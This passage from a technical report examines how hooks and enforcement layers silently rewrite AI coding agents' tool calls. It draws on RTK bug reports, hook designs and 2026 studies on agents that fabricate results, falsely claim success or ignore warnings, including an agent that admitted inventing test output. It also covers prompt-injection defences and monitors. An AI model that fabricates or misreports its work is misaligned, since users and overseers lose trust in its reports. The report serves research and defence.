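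- Docker Agent skips its `pre_tool_use` hooks for calls that it approves automatically, so a rewrite placed there never reaches those calls.
- When several Copilot hooks edit a subagent's response, each receives the original and the last edit wins. If one hook removes secrets and the next tidies the formatting, the parent agent receives a neatly formatted response with the secrets still in it.

### What the operator must add

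Products usually tell the model about a blocked call by default, but not about a changed one.

| Product | When a hook blocks a call | When a hook changes a call | How the operator can tell the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | The model receives the hook's reason | No note | `additionalContext` from the same hook |
| GitHub Copilot | The model receives the hook's reason | No note documented | `additionalContext` from a hook after the call |
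| Cursor | The model receives a message if the hook supplies one | No note documented | `additional_context` from a hook after the call |
| Gemini CLI | The model receives the hook's reason as a tool error | No note documented | `additionalContext` from a hook after the call |
| Crush | The model receives "Tool call blocked by hook" and the reason | A flag outside the text that the model reads | A note from the same hook, which Crush adds to the result |
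| CrewAI | The model receives "Tool execution blocked by hook" | No note documented | A note in the result that an after-call hook returns |

In Copilot, Cursor and Gemini CLI, the operator may therefore need two hooks, one to change the call and another to add a note explaining the change after the result comes back. GitHub's documentation says developers who use Copilot's software kit can add the note before the call instead. Cursor may allow this too. In *preToolUse*, a question on Cursor's forum, a user found that a note from a hook that ran before a denied call reached the model, and asked whether Cursor officially supports this. Docker Agent does not pass on extra context from hooks around tool calls, so the operator has to write the note into the tool's result.

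Where the note is placed affects whether the agent can trust it. The truthfulness condition requires a separate mark, which Copilot, Gemini CLI and Crush don't provide because they add the note to the text of the tool result. Claude Code comes closer by wrapping the note in a separate reminder. Anthropic recommends writing the note as a plain statement of fact, because Claude may treat text that reads like a system command as an attack and show it to the user instead of acting on it.

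All of these notes go to the model. An operator of Claude Code or Gemini CLI can also inform the user directly by filling in the `systemMessage` field, which both products display to the user. Cursor's equivalent for these hooks, `user_message`, appears only when a hook denies a call.

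## A case from use: rewritten commands in coding agents

RTK (Rust Token Killer) is an open-source tool that rewrites coding agents' shell commands to shorten their output and so save tokens, the small units of text that model providers charge for. It enforces no security policy, but it changes commands the way a silent enforcement layer would. A hook replaces the command without telling the agent, which then reasons from the output of the replacement. RTK's website listed 5.6 million downloads and more than 88,000 GitHub stars in December 2026. Users have described on its public bug tracker what happened when a rewrite went wrong.

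In Claude Code, RTK installs a PreToolUse hook. When Claude writes `git status`, the hook changes the command to `rtk git status`. RTK then runs git and returns a shortened version of the output. In one example from RTK's documentation, 40 lines become 3. "Claude never sees the rewrite", according to an April 2026 version of RTK's README. *TokenEconomizer* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of coding agents, likewise describes a hook that leaves the agent's tools and prompt unchanged. RTK's recommended installation adds a file of instructions about the tool, so Claude may know in general that a hook rewrites its commands, but it isn't told which ones.

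### A lint check that passes when it should fail

A *linter* is a program that checks source code for likely mistakes. In May 2026, a user opened issue 2094, *hook rewrite of `pnpm lint` discards package.json script body*, about a linter called ESLint. The user's example project defines a script named "lint" in its configuration file:

`eslint --max-warnings 0`

By default, ESLint lists warnings but still passes the code. With this flag, a single warning makes the check fail. Developers start the script by typing `pnpm lint`, and pnpm, a package manager that also runs scripts, looks up the command that the project defines as `lint`.

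The outcome reaches other software as an *exit code*, a number that a program returns when it ends. Zero means success and anything else means failure. The user wrote a two-line file, a.ts, that imports a function and never uses it, which earns one warning. The user then ran the check in three ways:

| Command | How ESLint runs | Exit code |
|---|---|---|
| `pnpm lint a.ts`, as the agent writes it | With `--max-warnings 0` | 1 |
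| `rtk lint a.ts`, as the hook rewrites it | With default settings | 0 |
| `rtk lint --max-warnings 0 a.ts`, typed in full | With `--max-warnings 0` | 1 |

The hook replaces the words `pnpm lint` with `rtk lint`, which starts ESLint directly without reading the project's script, so the flag is lost. The third run shows that RTK handles the flag correctly when it receives it.

An agent that runs this check before uploading its work gets a pass. After the upload, a server's automated checks run the project's own script, and the same code fails. Each time this happened, the user's team had to make an extra correction, which the user estimated added about 15 minutes. According to the team's note, the warning appeared in the local output and only the exit code was wrong, so the agent could see the warning but had no sign that it should have stopped the upload.

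This is the same pattern as variant (a) of the auditor example, in which the mail server's "sent" was genuine but belonged to a different email. ESLint did exit with 0, but for a command the agent had not written. If the agent's transcript still shows `pnpm lint` and the agent tells its user that this command passes, it makes a sincere false report. *Exit 3 `updatedInput` mutations silently dropped in permissive Claude Code Bash modes* (2026), a report filed by a user, found that Claude Code's session log records commands as Claude wrote them, before the hook runs. The user was investigating rewrites that never took effect, and had to work out which command had run from the layout of its output.

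The rewrite can cause worse problems than a missing flag. If a project's script runs another check before ESLint, the rewrite drops that check. In *pnpm lint causing issue when ESLint isn't used* (2026), a user whose project uses a different linter, Biome, reports that RTK still turned `pnpm lint` into an ESLint command, and that the agent kept retrying despite several notes about it in its instructions. A reviewer of a proposed change to RTK found that `npm test`, which can run any test program a project chooses, would always run Vitest. KuSh (2026), who had proposed the change, replied that the existing rule already did this.

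### Wrong text, wrong exit code, or both

RTK can also run the right command and summarize its output wrongly. In issue 1772, *tsc wrapper* (2026), a user describes testing RTK on a file that stored text where the code required a number. When the user ran tsc, the compiler that checks for such errors in the TypeScript language, RTK reported the error. When the user added `--pretty`, an option that colours the output, RTK printed "TypeScript: No errors found". The exit code was 2 both times, which correctly indicated failure. The user suspects that RTK looks for error lines in a fixed format, misses them when they contain colour codes, and treats a count of zero as success. The user had come across the problem in a Claude Code session, where RTK hid type errors that later made a deployment fail.

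Issue 2185, *go build failure misreported as "Go build: Success"* (2026), concerns the build command of the Go programming language. The user ran it in an empty folder, and Go returned an error message and exit code 1. RTK passed on the exit code but replaced the message with "Go build: Success". RTK reported ordinary mistakes in the code correctly, and only errors in an unfamiliar format were reported as successes. Another user had already reported the same message in *go build* (2026), after trying to build a program that did not exist.

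With `git push`, which uploads work to a shared copy of the project, both the message and the exit code were wrong. Issue 1581, *rtk git push reports "ok (up-to-date)" when push is rejected by GitHub* (2026), describes a push that GitHub refused because the target branch accepted changes only after a review. RTK printed "ok (up-to-date)" and returned exit code 0, and Claude Code then told the user that the push had succeeded. The cause is still unclear. The user suggested that git might return a success code for this kind of refusal, but a push that bypassed RTK's filter returned exit code 1.

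| Issue | Command | Text | Exit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2094 | `pnpm lint` | Warning shown, in the team's case | Wrong: 0 instead of 1 |
| 1772 | `tsc --pretty` | Wrong: "No errors found" | Right: 2 |
| 2185 | `go build` | Wrong: "Success" | Right: 1 |
| 1581 | `git push` | Wrong: "ok (up-to-date)" | Wrong: 0 instead of 1 |

The push is the only one of the four for which the issue records what the agent told its user. The agent's report was false but sincere. It most closely matches variant (b) of the auditor example, because the reassuring text came from the software in between, though here by accident.

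The type-check and Go cases are harder to classify. If the model receives only the command's text output, a report that the build succeeded matches everything it saw. If its software also passes on the exit code, the transcript contains both a success message and a failure code for the same command, and an agent that reports success has ignored the failure code.

### Searches that come back short

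An agent uses search commands to decide what to read next, so a shortened answer can mislead it without any error. *Auto-rewriting discovery commands can lose exact file/path semantics for agents* (2026) describes a Claude Code session in which the agent looked for a folder named "copywriting". The ordinary command would have returned the folder's full path. RTK returned "1F 1D: skills/ copywriting", which left out most of the path the agent needed to open the folder.

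The agent then searched for a file by a pattern in its path, and RTK reported zero matches. The user read the code and concluded that RTK's version of the command did not support path patterns. The agent widened its search and ended up reading old session logs. The user calls the report of zero matches "a false observation" rather than a crash. It resembles the shortened database result in variant (c), except that nobody chose what to leave out.

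*Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) reports a related failure in an experimental version of RTK that groups and ranks search results. Some commands passed search results to a second program that counted the lines to get the number of matches. Because RTK had replaced the usual one line per match with a ranked summary, the count was wrong, and no error appeared. The paper describes a guard that turns ranking off whenever another program reads the output.

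Their study also tested whether shortening tool output saves money. The experimental version cut the tool output that reached the model by 38.4%, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool output had made up only about 3% of the cost. An agent that is missing information may also search again or take extra steps, each of which sends the whole conversation back to the model.

### When the agent sees the rewritten command

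Issue 2280, *RTK rewrites confuse LLM resulting in loops* (2026), describes a user running OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with the model Kimi K2.6. The model tried to run ruff, a Python linter, but its transcript showed `rtk ruff check`. The result was "Ruff: No issues found".

The model attributed the extra word to its own typing error, writing "I keep accidentally typing 'rtk' instead of 'ruff'". It then tried to run the actual command to be safe, but the hook rewrote that too. The user's excerpt shows the same command four times, with the same explanation after each of the first three.

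In this case the result was correct, and the transcript showed the command that actually ran. But the rewriting was undisclosed, because the model had no indication that other software had changed the command. A one-line note would probably have prevented the loop.

RTK avoids the problem in some other products by having the model write the `rtk` command itself. In the command-line version of GitHub Copilot, RTK's hook denies the original command and suggests the RTK version, according to RTK's README from August 2026. For OpenAI's Codex, RTK installs written instructions instead of a hook.

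### Repairs, and how to get the full output

RTK's maintainers have fixed several faults of this kind. RTK (2026) made `rtk lint` return the linter's exit code in a February release, which is why the third run in the lint example gave the right result. In March a maintainer merged *fix(git): propagate exit codes in push/pull/fetch/stash/worktree* (2026). Until then, RTK had printed "FAILED" after a failed push but returned a success code, the reverse of the type-check problem. According to release notes from April 2026, RTK now also passes on GitHub's own response to a merge request "instead of canned response".

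By August 2026 the Go issue was closed, but the push issue was still open. The lint issue was open in July. Its reporter had suggested three fixes and preferred the simplest, which was to stop rewriting commands that each project defines for itself. In *fix(rewrite): route pnpm lint through rtk pnpm*, TechWizard9999 had already proposed sending `pnpm lint` through pnpm so that RTK no longer forces it into an ESLint command.

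The people who reported the type-check and Go issues both asked that RTK never print a success message when the exit code signals failure. That rule would have prevented both errors, but it would not help with the lint check, because ESLint does exit with 0 once the flag is gone. For that case, the person who reported the lint issue suggested an automatic test that runs every supported command with and without RTK and compares the exit codes.

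An agent can get the unfiltered output by putting `rtk proxy` before a command. RTK also saves the full output of a failed command to a file and tells the agent where it is, and an operator can exempt chosen commands from rewriting. But `rtk proxy` helps only if the agent has a reason to doubt the filtered output, and "ok (up-to-date)" gives it no such reason. By default, RTK saves the full output only when a command fails, so it would save none for a check that wrongly passes. Running the lint check again through `rtk lint` would repeat the same mistake.

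Agents do sometimes become suspicious, but not always of the right thing. In one case, RTK shortened the output of a successful build to "cargo build (0 crates compiled)". Claude read this as a possible error and tried several workarounds, including `rtk proxy`. *include "Finished" line in cargo build/check success output* proposes restoring the line that shows the build has finished.

RTK's website states that the tool preserves error messages, diffs and stack traces "in full", but the bug reports show that some versions did not. The August README also describes trimming Python test traces and reducing the context around changed lines, which is hard to reconcile with the website's claim.

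RTK has since expanded beyond shell commands. An optional extension can have a small model summarize a 4,000-line file, and the agent then reads the summary instead of the file. Users can also install rewriting rules shared by others, which the website warns that RTK does not review.

### How common the failures are

These reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because people file an issue when something breaks and nobody counts the rewrites that worked. The lint, type-check and Go reports include steps that anyone can repeat, so they are good evidence that the fault existed in the version tested. The push report and the search session depend more on one user's account of what an agent did.

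*Agentic fuzzer + 7 filter bug fixes* (PLNech, 2026) is closer to a systematic test. PLNech, who works on the search company Algolia's separate copy of RTK, used a language model to devise commands that might break the filters, and compared RTK's output with the original. The final set had 139 fixed tests across 35 command families. The failure rate fell from 28% to 16% after seven repairs, and PLNech attributes the remaining failures to design choices or known limitations.

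One of the seven bugs silently cut off long code changes after 100 lines, so an agent reviewing a change could miss whole files. By May 2026, RTK's developers had independently fixed most of the seven, including that one. PLNech chose the tests because they looked likely to fail, so the percentages are weak evidence about everyday use. The percentages also count differences in output, many of which would never lead to a false report.

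### Files that were never on the disk

A user of Google's Antigravity could not even tell which part of the system had gone wrong. *Antigravity bug* (2026) describes a May 2026 session in which the agent presented changes to seven files, two of them new. After the user clicked "Accept all", the agent reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, and its write-up included the output of passing tests. The user then searched the whole disk and found neither new file. The project's history contained no trace of the work.

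When the user presented this evidence, the agent wrote that its file-writing tool had returned "Created file" while the changes were still waiting in a temporary area for the user's approval. If that is right, its claim to have created the files was a sincere false report, caused by a tool message that described a proposal as a finished action. The agent also wrote that it had invented the test output, which would make that part of the report fabricated.

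However, the explanation comes from the same model that wrote the false report, and a model cannot inspect the software around it. The agent's account also changed. It first wrote that it had made up the test results, and later that it did not know why its commands had returned successful output for files that did not exist. The second version would put the fault in the software that runs the commands. The user asked Google to investigate both possibilities. The searches of the disk prove that the report was false, but only an execution record could show whether the agent was misled about the tests or made them up.

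## Whether agents notice, and what they then report

Bug reports show that software between an agent and its tools can mislead the agent, but they don't show how often agents notice. Several experiments from 2026 measure this by deliberately making tools fail in ways that imitate accidents, such as returning an outdated value, cutting off a file or ignoring a search filter. None of the studies covered here tests an enforcement layer that rewrites calls to apply a policy. Their results are still relevant, because an agent that receives a wrong result cannot see whether an accident or a policy produced it.

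### How often agents notice

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, directly measured whether agents notice faulty tool results. Kraishan ran six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, with at most one fault per run. Three kinds of fault came with an explicit error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number changed by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing. An AI judge read what the agent wrote next and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

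The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. But they also did so in 26.8% of runs where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% probably includes some false alarms that coincided with a real fault. The measure also misses any agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it.

In a second test with two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every tool call whether the result was as expected, but detection barely changed. By Kraishan's account, Sun and colleagues found in 2024 that a short warning did help models spot errors from a faulty calculator. Those models were asked to judge one output, while Kraishan's had to notice the problem in the middle of a task.

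Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, found lower rates with a stricter measure, which counted a model as noticing a problem only if it identified the problem and did something about it. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 167 cases from nine e-commerce workflows. Each model took over a half-finished task whose history contained a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit failure. In one example of a plausible wrong value, a profile tool labels a user who mostly watches local football as interested in blockchain.

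The models noticed 21% to 34% of the plausible wrong values. They completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when the value was correct, 51% to 56% when the failure was explicit, and 28% to 40% when the value was silently wrong. They noticed wrong numbers most often, in 34% of cases, and categories that were too broad or too narrow least often, in 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a wrong category looks odd only in context.

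Twenty of the 167 cases involved an altered argument in an earlier call instead of an altered result. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to rewriting a call. However, the model could see the altered argument in its history, whereas a rewriting layer may leave the model's own version in the transcript. The main results also combine these 20 cases with the other 147.

*When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, finds the same difference between silent and explicit faults. It reports recovery rates 37.15% lower for silent faults and attributes this to agents trusting corrupted results too much.

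### When the tool returns nothing usable

Sethi and colleagues built a test in which the only honest answer is that the tool failed. Each of 1,024 questions asks for an exact value from a fictional internal system, such as an account balance, and every call to the tool returns the same unusable result. The main analysis covers the 688 questions that fall within the tool's stated purpose. The main model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was given a short prompt like one an operator might write. The researchers call an answer dishonest if it presents a value without a warning, or withholds the value and gives a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

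Overall, 14.1% of answers were dishonest, but the rate depended heavily on whether the result carried an error status.

| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error | 0.0% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| Corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated or expired data | OK | 18.6% |
| Result without the needed field | OK | 14.0% |
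| Empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| Result cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |

The highest rate of dishonest answers, 45.3%, came from the placeholder that GitHub's sample hook uses to hide passwords. That figure includes answers that repeated the placeholder as if it were the real value, as well as answers that invented a value. Even so, agents did not reliably give an honest report when a result contained a visible sign of editing.

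Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87% by adding an instruction. It tells the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before its answer, and lists the kinds of result that count as failed. The instruction improved 92 answers and made one worse. Two other instructions told the model to verify the result but did not give it a failure status to report, and they left 4.5% and 6.5% of answers dishonest. The researchers conclude that a model needs an explicit alternative to answering.

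This test does not cover results that look usable but are false. If an email call returned a faked "sent", an agent following the instruction would presumably write "OK" and report that the email had gone out.

Singh (2026), in *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, found a much higher rate in a similar test. Singh gave four models empty, missing or malformed results with a success code, and 56.6% of the valid responses were fabricated. The two tests used different tools, models and prompts, so their rates are not directly comparable.

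### When the tool returns only part of the data

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Across 2,100 runs with nine types of fault, the researchers compared each final answer with the known correct one. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of runs, gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable in 37.1%, and stated something wrong or unsupported in 17.3%. The researchers call this last outcome fabrication.

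The fabrication rate varied widely with the fault. It was 6.1% for a locked database and 15.3% when the system denied permission to read a file, but 38.3% for "partial success", in which the tool returned incomplete data that looked normal. In one such run, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00", when the correct total was $48,750. This fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired, for example because the tool had returned only one row, so the rate among runs with incomplete data is probably higher than 38.3%.

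A further experiment varied only what the failing call returned. The agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with a denial.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested whether reasoning protects against these errors by stopping the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting. Fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial success. They suggest that reasoning gives an agent a chance to question data before using it. Kraishan found that models with an extra reasoning phase flagged problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one, which seems to point the other way. However, Kaynar and colleagues removed reasoning from the same agents, while some of Kraishan's pairs also differed in their training. The two results do not settle whether more reasoning would help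 an agent notice a silent rewrite.

Telling the agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value helped only with some faults. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when the system denied permission, but on partial success it went from 38% to 40%. Kaynar and colleagues point out that such an instruction cannot help an agent that has not noticed anything missing.

A second, stronger model that monitored the agents had a similar weakness. Together with code that compared answers against tool results, it cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% in partial-success runs. The monitor stepped in only after an error had appeared, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-success runs. The code could not catch a total calculated from incomplete rows, because the total matched the rows the agent had received. It would also miss the shortfall in variant (c),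 where the finance manager's agent receives 310 of 350 sales and correctly counts 310.

### Wrong counts, with and without a warning

In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The server sometimes made an error, such as ignoring a condition, but still returned a normal-looking number. It made the same error every time the agent asked, and it returned only the count, so the agent could not check the records.

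Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs with a fault, ranging from 32% to 87%. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59.0%, 62.3% and 89.4% of runs. The fault is also common outside the laboratory, where 11 of 15 public research databases tested silently mishandled at least one plausible mistake in a request.

The researchers' software can detect many of these errors by sending two extra queries. If N is the number of records that match, then for any conditions A and B,

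N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

For example, sales in France over $1,000 plus sales in France of $1,000 or less must equal all sales in France. If the server ignores the amount condition, all three queries return the total for France, and the two parts add up to twice that total.

Agents often reported a wrong result even after the error had been detected. In one test, an AI judge saw the results of the extra queries and flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault. The agents received this verdict as advice but still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of the flagged runs. When the software issued a warning, 70.1% of the open models' answers were still wrong. With an earlier version of the warning, the agents expressed much less confidence than usual, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

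Telling the agents that they could answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers after a warning to 18.2% on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 59%. When the software withheld the suspect count and accepted only counts that had passed the check, wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and no open model exceeded 4%.

Blocking reduced wrong answers mainly by leaving questions unanswered. In runs with a fault, correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, while accuracy in runs without a fault stayed the same. On six types of fault that Dip and colleagues designed later, blocking reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%, because the check missed some of the new faults.

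These results suggest that attaching a note to a result does not guarantee a true report. But the warnings in this study marked a number as unreliable without supplying a better one. A note such as "Policy: sent to compliance instead" gives the agent what actually happened, which may be easier to report, though the study does not test this.

### False reports when the tools work

Agents also falsely claim success when nobody has tampered with their tools. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied recorded runs from two benchmarks. The first has 9,876 runs by eight models on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agent's closing message claimed success in nearly half of the failed airline and shop tasks, but in only 3% of the failed telecoms tasks.

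In the telecoms tasks, a simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani thinks this may have discouraged false claims, but warns that 15 such cases in one domain cannot prove it.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents work with apps for email, payments and shopping, and some of them record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. In 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". These agents used older models, such as GPT-4o. In a typical case, the agent looked up information, changed nothing, and declared the task complete.

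Advani also asked other models to identify the false claims. Their best score was 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In the customer-service runs, the models tended to take a confident closing message as evidence that the work had been done.

Advani labelled the customer-service runs by the wording of the closing message and by whether the task had failed. These criteria could include an agent that truthfully reported one completed step in a task that failed for another reason. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, looked more closely at the airline tasks and found that in 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that the airline's policy forbids. An agent may therefore truthfully report cancelling a booking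 that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

An explicit error doesn't always lead to an honest report either. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, gave nine models tasks in professional settings such as medicine and finance, and every tool failure came with an error message. In the tool-use tasks, the models misrepresented what had happened in 2% to 24% of runs. When the researchers added pressure, a reward, weak oversight or a conflicting goal, they did so in 27% to 81% of runs. Sethi and colleagues' model gave no dishonest answers after an explicit error, but it had only one value to look up and faced none of these added conditions.

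### Missing information and ignored information

These studies use words such as "fabrication" and "deception" for quite different errors. Comparing each report with the agent's transcript shows whether an error occurred because the agent lacked information or because it had the information but did not use it.

| Case | What the transcript contained | Kind of false report |
|---|---|---|
| Dip and colleagues: wrong count, no warning | A plausible count and nothing that contradicted it | Sincere |
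| Kaynar and colleagues: partial success | Data that looked complete | Mostly sincere |
| Zhang and colleagues: plausible wrong value | The value, sometimes with context that made it doubtful | Mixed |
| Sethi and colleagues: unusable result | A placeholder, damaged text or no value | Mostly fabricated |
| Dip and colleagues: flagged count | The count and a warning about it | Fabricated, unless the report mentions the doubt |
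| Xu and colleagues: failed tool | An error message | Fabricated |
| Advani: claimed success | Accurate results that did not show the task was complete | Mostly fabricated |

Kaynar and colleagues, for example, count the agent's report of $32,000 in revenue as fabricated because it was wrong, but if nothing showed that rows were missing, it is a sincere false report. Some of Sethi and colleagues' cases are also debatable. In one, the result was "Query executed, no rows returned", and an agent could reasonably conclude that no record exists.

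Other cases fall in between. In one of Kraishan's examples, a tool reports more fuel than the tank can hold. If the tank's capacity appears earlier in the transcript, a report that repeats the fuel level contradicts the agent's own results and so counts as fabricated, even though the agent overlooked a conflict rather than inventing a value.

The distinction also explains why remedies work in some cases and not in others. The status line, the honesty instruction and permission to say "cannot be determined" all helped when the transcript already showed a problem, but the honesty instruction did nothing when incomplete data looked complete. A perfectly faked result also leaves no sign of a problem in the transcript, so better instructions alone are unlikely to prevent the false report.

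### What clues an agent could use

By the formula in the first section, a model's response y depends only on the text it receives. If a layer drops an email and returns exactly what the mail server would have returned, that text is the same as for a delivered email, so

P(y | faked "sent") = P(y | real "sent")

An agent will raise doubts about a faked result exactly as often as about a real one, unless the two differ in some way or the agent gathers more evidence. This follows from how the model works and needs no experiment.

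After sending an email, the agent could check the result by opening the sent-mail folder. In variant (a) the folder would list the compliance mailbox as the recipient, and in variant (b) it would contain no email to the auditor. This second call also passes through the layer, but the change stays hidden only if the layer is programmed to alter the folder's contents too. The layer must also keep the results consistent across every other way the agent can check.

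Repeating the original call is less useful. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark was designed so that asking the original tool again generally returned accurate data. Among runs in which the model noticed a problem, it completed 66% of the tasks when it asked again and 39% when it did not. In Dip and colleagues' test, the server repeated its error, and sending every call twice left 74.4% of answers wrong. A policy rule would normally behave like that server, because it applies every time.

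Agents seldom recheck data. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models returned to the original tool in only 147 of at most 1,670 runs with a wrong value. Kaynar and colleagues found that in 91% of runs, agents that received partial or malformed data repeated the call at most once.

*Implausible values.* Besides the overfull fuel tank, Kraishan mentions a list that has lost an item and a stock symbol that belongs to a different company. A reply of "sent" contains no value that could look implausible, but a real mail server might also return a message number in a particular format, which a careless fake would lack.

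*Totals that do not add up.* Dip and colleagues' check catches a server that ignores a condition, but they note that it misses errors that are consistent across all queries. In variant (c), the layer removes the same 40 rows every time, so the counts of sales above and below $1,000 still add up to 310 and the check passes. To detect the missing rows, the agent would need another source, such as a monthly summary that gives the total as 350.

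Some software shows the agent the rewritten call as if the agent had written it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognise text that somebody else has inserted into their earlier messages. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of passages that contradicted its usual preferences, such as a liking for indie games over blockbusters, with no false positives. A changed email address gives a model much less to recognise. In RTK's case, the model mistook the inserted word for its own typing error.

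Response time might help an agent detect a layer that writes the "sent" reply itself, because the layer may answer faster than a mail server could. But the model reads text and has no clock, so it can use this clue only if its software records how long each call took. The layer could also hide the difference by waiting before it answers. None of these studies measures whether agents use timing.

An agent's instructions can give it a reason to doubt a faked result. If they forbid outside email after the agent reads customer records, an attempt to send one should be refused, so a result of "sent" is suspect. The agent has this clue even when the result is faked perfectly, but it helps only if the agent remembers the rule when it writes its report.

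| Clue | (a) Recipient changed | (b) "Sent" faked | (c) Rows removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading back | Folder shows the compliance mailbox | Folder shows no email | The same query returns 310 again |
| Implausible values | None, unless the confirmation names the recipient | None, unless the format is wrong | A total of 350 in another source |
| Timing | Nearly normal, because the server did send an email | Possibly too fast | Nearly normal |
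| What the layer must do to remove the clues | Edit the folder and the confirmation | Invent a complete sent email | Apply the same filter to every source |

### An experiment on deliberate rewriting

The accidental faults suggest that agents will accept many silent rewrites, but they do not provide a rate. Most of the injected faults affect information an agent reads, while variants (a) and (b) affect an action it takes. A short confirmation also contains fewer clues than a wrong number or category, which would make a rewrite harder to notice than these faults. But an agent may know the policy, or may begin to suspect a rewrite after meeting it many times.

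An experiment could measure this with the auditor's email. The same agent would carry out the same set of tasks under five conditions, in which the enforcement layer would:

- let the email through;
- block it and say so;
- redirect it and say so;
- redirect it without saying so;
- drop it and return "sent".

A parallel set of database tasks would compare complete results, results with rows removed and a notice, and results with rows removed silently.

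The experiment would also vary what other information the agent had. Some agents would have no access to the sent-mail folder, some would see its true contents, and some would see contents the layer had edited to match its false result. Half would have the policy in their instructions. Half would also receive a general notice that software may change their calls, much like the instructions RTK installs.

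The researchers would record what was executed on the far side of the layer and use that record to separate sincere false reports from fabricated ones, which most existing studies do not do. They would also record whether the agent opened the folder before reporting, and ask it afterwards whether the auditor had received the email and how sure it was.

The condition with a faked "sent" result, no folder and no policy in the instructions would test the set-up. Reports in that condition should match those for a delivered email, apart from chance differences. If they differ by more than that, some clue has reached the agent, perhaps through the format of the result.

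The most informative condition is one in which the agent's action is silently rewritten but the folder shows what actually happened. If agents usually open the folder and correct their reports, silent rewriting would cause fewer false reports than the existing studies suggest, and it would also hide the policy poorly. If they rarely do, users would receive false reports even when the agent could have learned the truth with one tool call.

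The researchers need delivered emails for comparison because agents also raise false alarms. If agents questioned 27% of genuine results, as in Kraishan's study, the researchers would need about 340 independent runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 37%. They would need more in practice because repeated runs of the same task tend to resemble each other.

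## What hiding the change protects

Attackers can plant instructions for an agent in a document or web page, which is called *prompt injection*. When an agent may be following such instructions, an enforcement layer has a good reason to hide what it does, because any information it gives the agent may help the attacker.

### Three things to hide

In the case of the email to the auditor, a designer might want to hide the rule itself, the reason this particular email broke it, or the fact that the layer blocked anything at all.

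| Answer to the agent | Rule | Reason | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blocked: no outside email after reading customer records" | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| "Blocked because of the recipient" | Partly shown | Shown | Shown |
| "Blocked by policy" | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
| "Mail server unavailable" | Hidden | Hidden behind a false one | Looks like a fault |
| "Sent" | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

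A message that says only "blocked by policy" meets the truthfulness condition while keeping both the rule and the reason secret. An argument for secrecy therefore supports falsely reporting an action as "sent" only if it shows that the fact that the action was blocked must also be hidden.

### An attacker who tries again

An attacker who learns that a request was blocked can change it and try again, and some attacks in Ray's experiments succeeded only when the gate was on. An agent that is falsely told "sent" has no reason to try another way, because as far as it can tell, it has already carried out the planted instruction.

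Hiding the change deceives the agent but not necessarily the attacker. Someone waiting for stolen records at an outside address will notice that nothing arrives and may plant a new instruction.

A layer can also make retries less useful without hiding the block. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection. Before the agent reads any untrusted content, the defence turns the user's request into a fixed contract that lists the permitted actions and where each argument's value may come from. If the agent proposes a call outside the contract, APEX refuses it and tries to rebuild a correct call from values it has already verified.

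If that fails, APEX stops the agent and starts a fresh one. The new agent receives the task, the surviving results and a record of what APEX denied, but not the conversation that contained the planted instruction. The agent cannot propose the refused value again, and if the same conflict keeps recurring, APEX abandons that part of the task.

This recovery step mainly helps the user. On ASB-OPI, a set of attacks through tool results, the agent completed 85.05% of users' tasks under attack with the recovery step and 62.20% without it. No attack succeeded in either case. On MCPTox, which hides instructions in tool descriptions, the agent completed 75.52% of tasks with recovery and 48.15% without. No attacks succeeded with recovery, and 1.11% succeeded without it.

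### Decoys

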